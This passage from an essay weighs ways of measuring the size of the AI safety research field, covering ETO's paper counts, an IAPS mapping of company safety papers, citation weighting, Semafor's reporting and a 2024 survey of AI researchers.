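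If the concern is severe harm, a broad definition of safety research strengthens the case that the field is neglected, because most of what ETO counts, such as work on noisy data or unfair credit scores, has little direct bearing on catastrophe. In the three-conference count, the subdomains for dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and deception, control, model organisms and biorisk have 106 papers in total, or 0.2 percent of all accepted papers. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* used a similarly strict test, counting research on making systems unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks, and found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. These counts are lower bounds, because interpretability or oversight research done for other reasons may also help to prevent severe harm.

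Because some company research is unpublished, the true share of safety research could be higher or lower than the published share. Semafor pointed out that OpenAI was not among the major contributors in ETO's data, that companies would say safety is built into their ordinary work, and that large technology firms had been publishing less since ChatGPT. The published share is too low if companies keep their safety work private, but too high if they mainly keep methods for building better models private, which seems more likely. ETO says it cannot know how much research is unpublished.

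Paper counts also give a workshop paper by two students the same weight as a year's work by a large team. Weighting papers by citations is a rough correction. ETO's safety articles from 2017–2022 averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles. Multiplying these averages by the article counts gives safety about 5 percent of all citations to AI research, twice its share of articles. In the next report the safety average was 28, still well above 16. This suggests that safety research gets more attention than its share of papers implies. But papers on popular subjects get more citations, and a few papers on adversarial examples with thousands of citations each can raise the average substantially. Citation counts also don't measure whether the research makes any system safer.

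Semafor also presented the opposing view, that 30,000 safety papers is a significant number for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety were written before the Model T. The comparison is weak because there weren't a million papers on cars in total then either. It does raise the fair question of what share would be enough, but the counts don't settle it, because it depends on how dangerous the systems are and how hard the problems are to solve.

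Asking researchers directly avoids the problem of counting papers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70 percent of respondents thought AI safety research should have a higher priority than it did, about the same as in the 2022 survey. The older wording of the question defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks instead of improving capabilities, which would exclude some of the robustness papers in ETO's count. The headlines about 2 percent can't have shaped the answers, because the survey came out before them, in January 2024. Respondents were still judging from their own impressions of how much safety research existed, and the survey didn't measure how accurate those impressions were.
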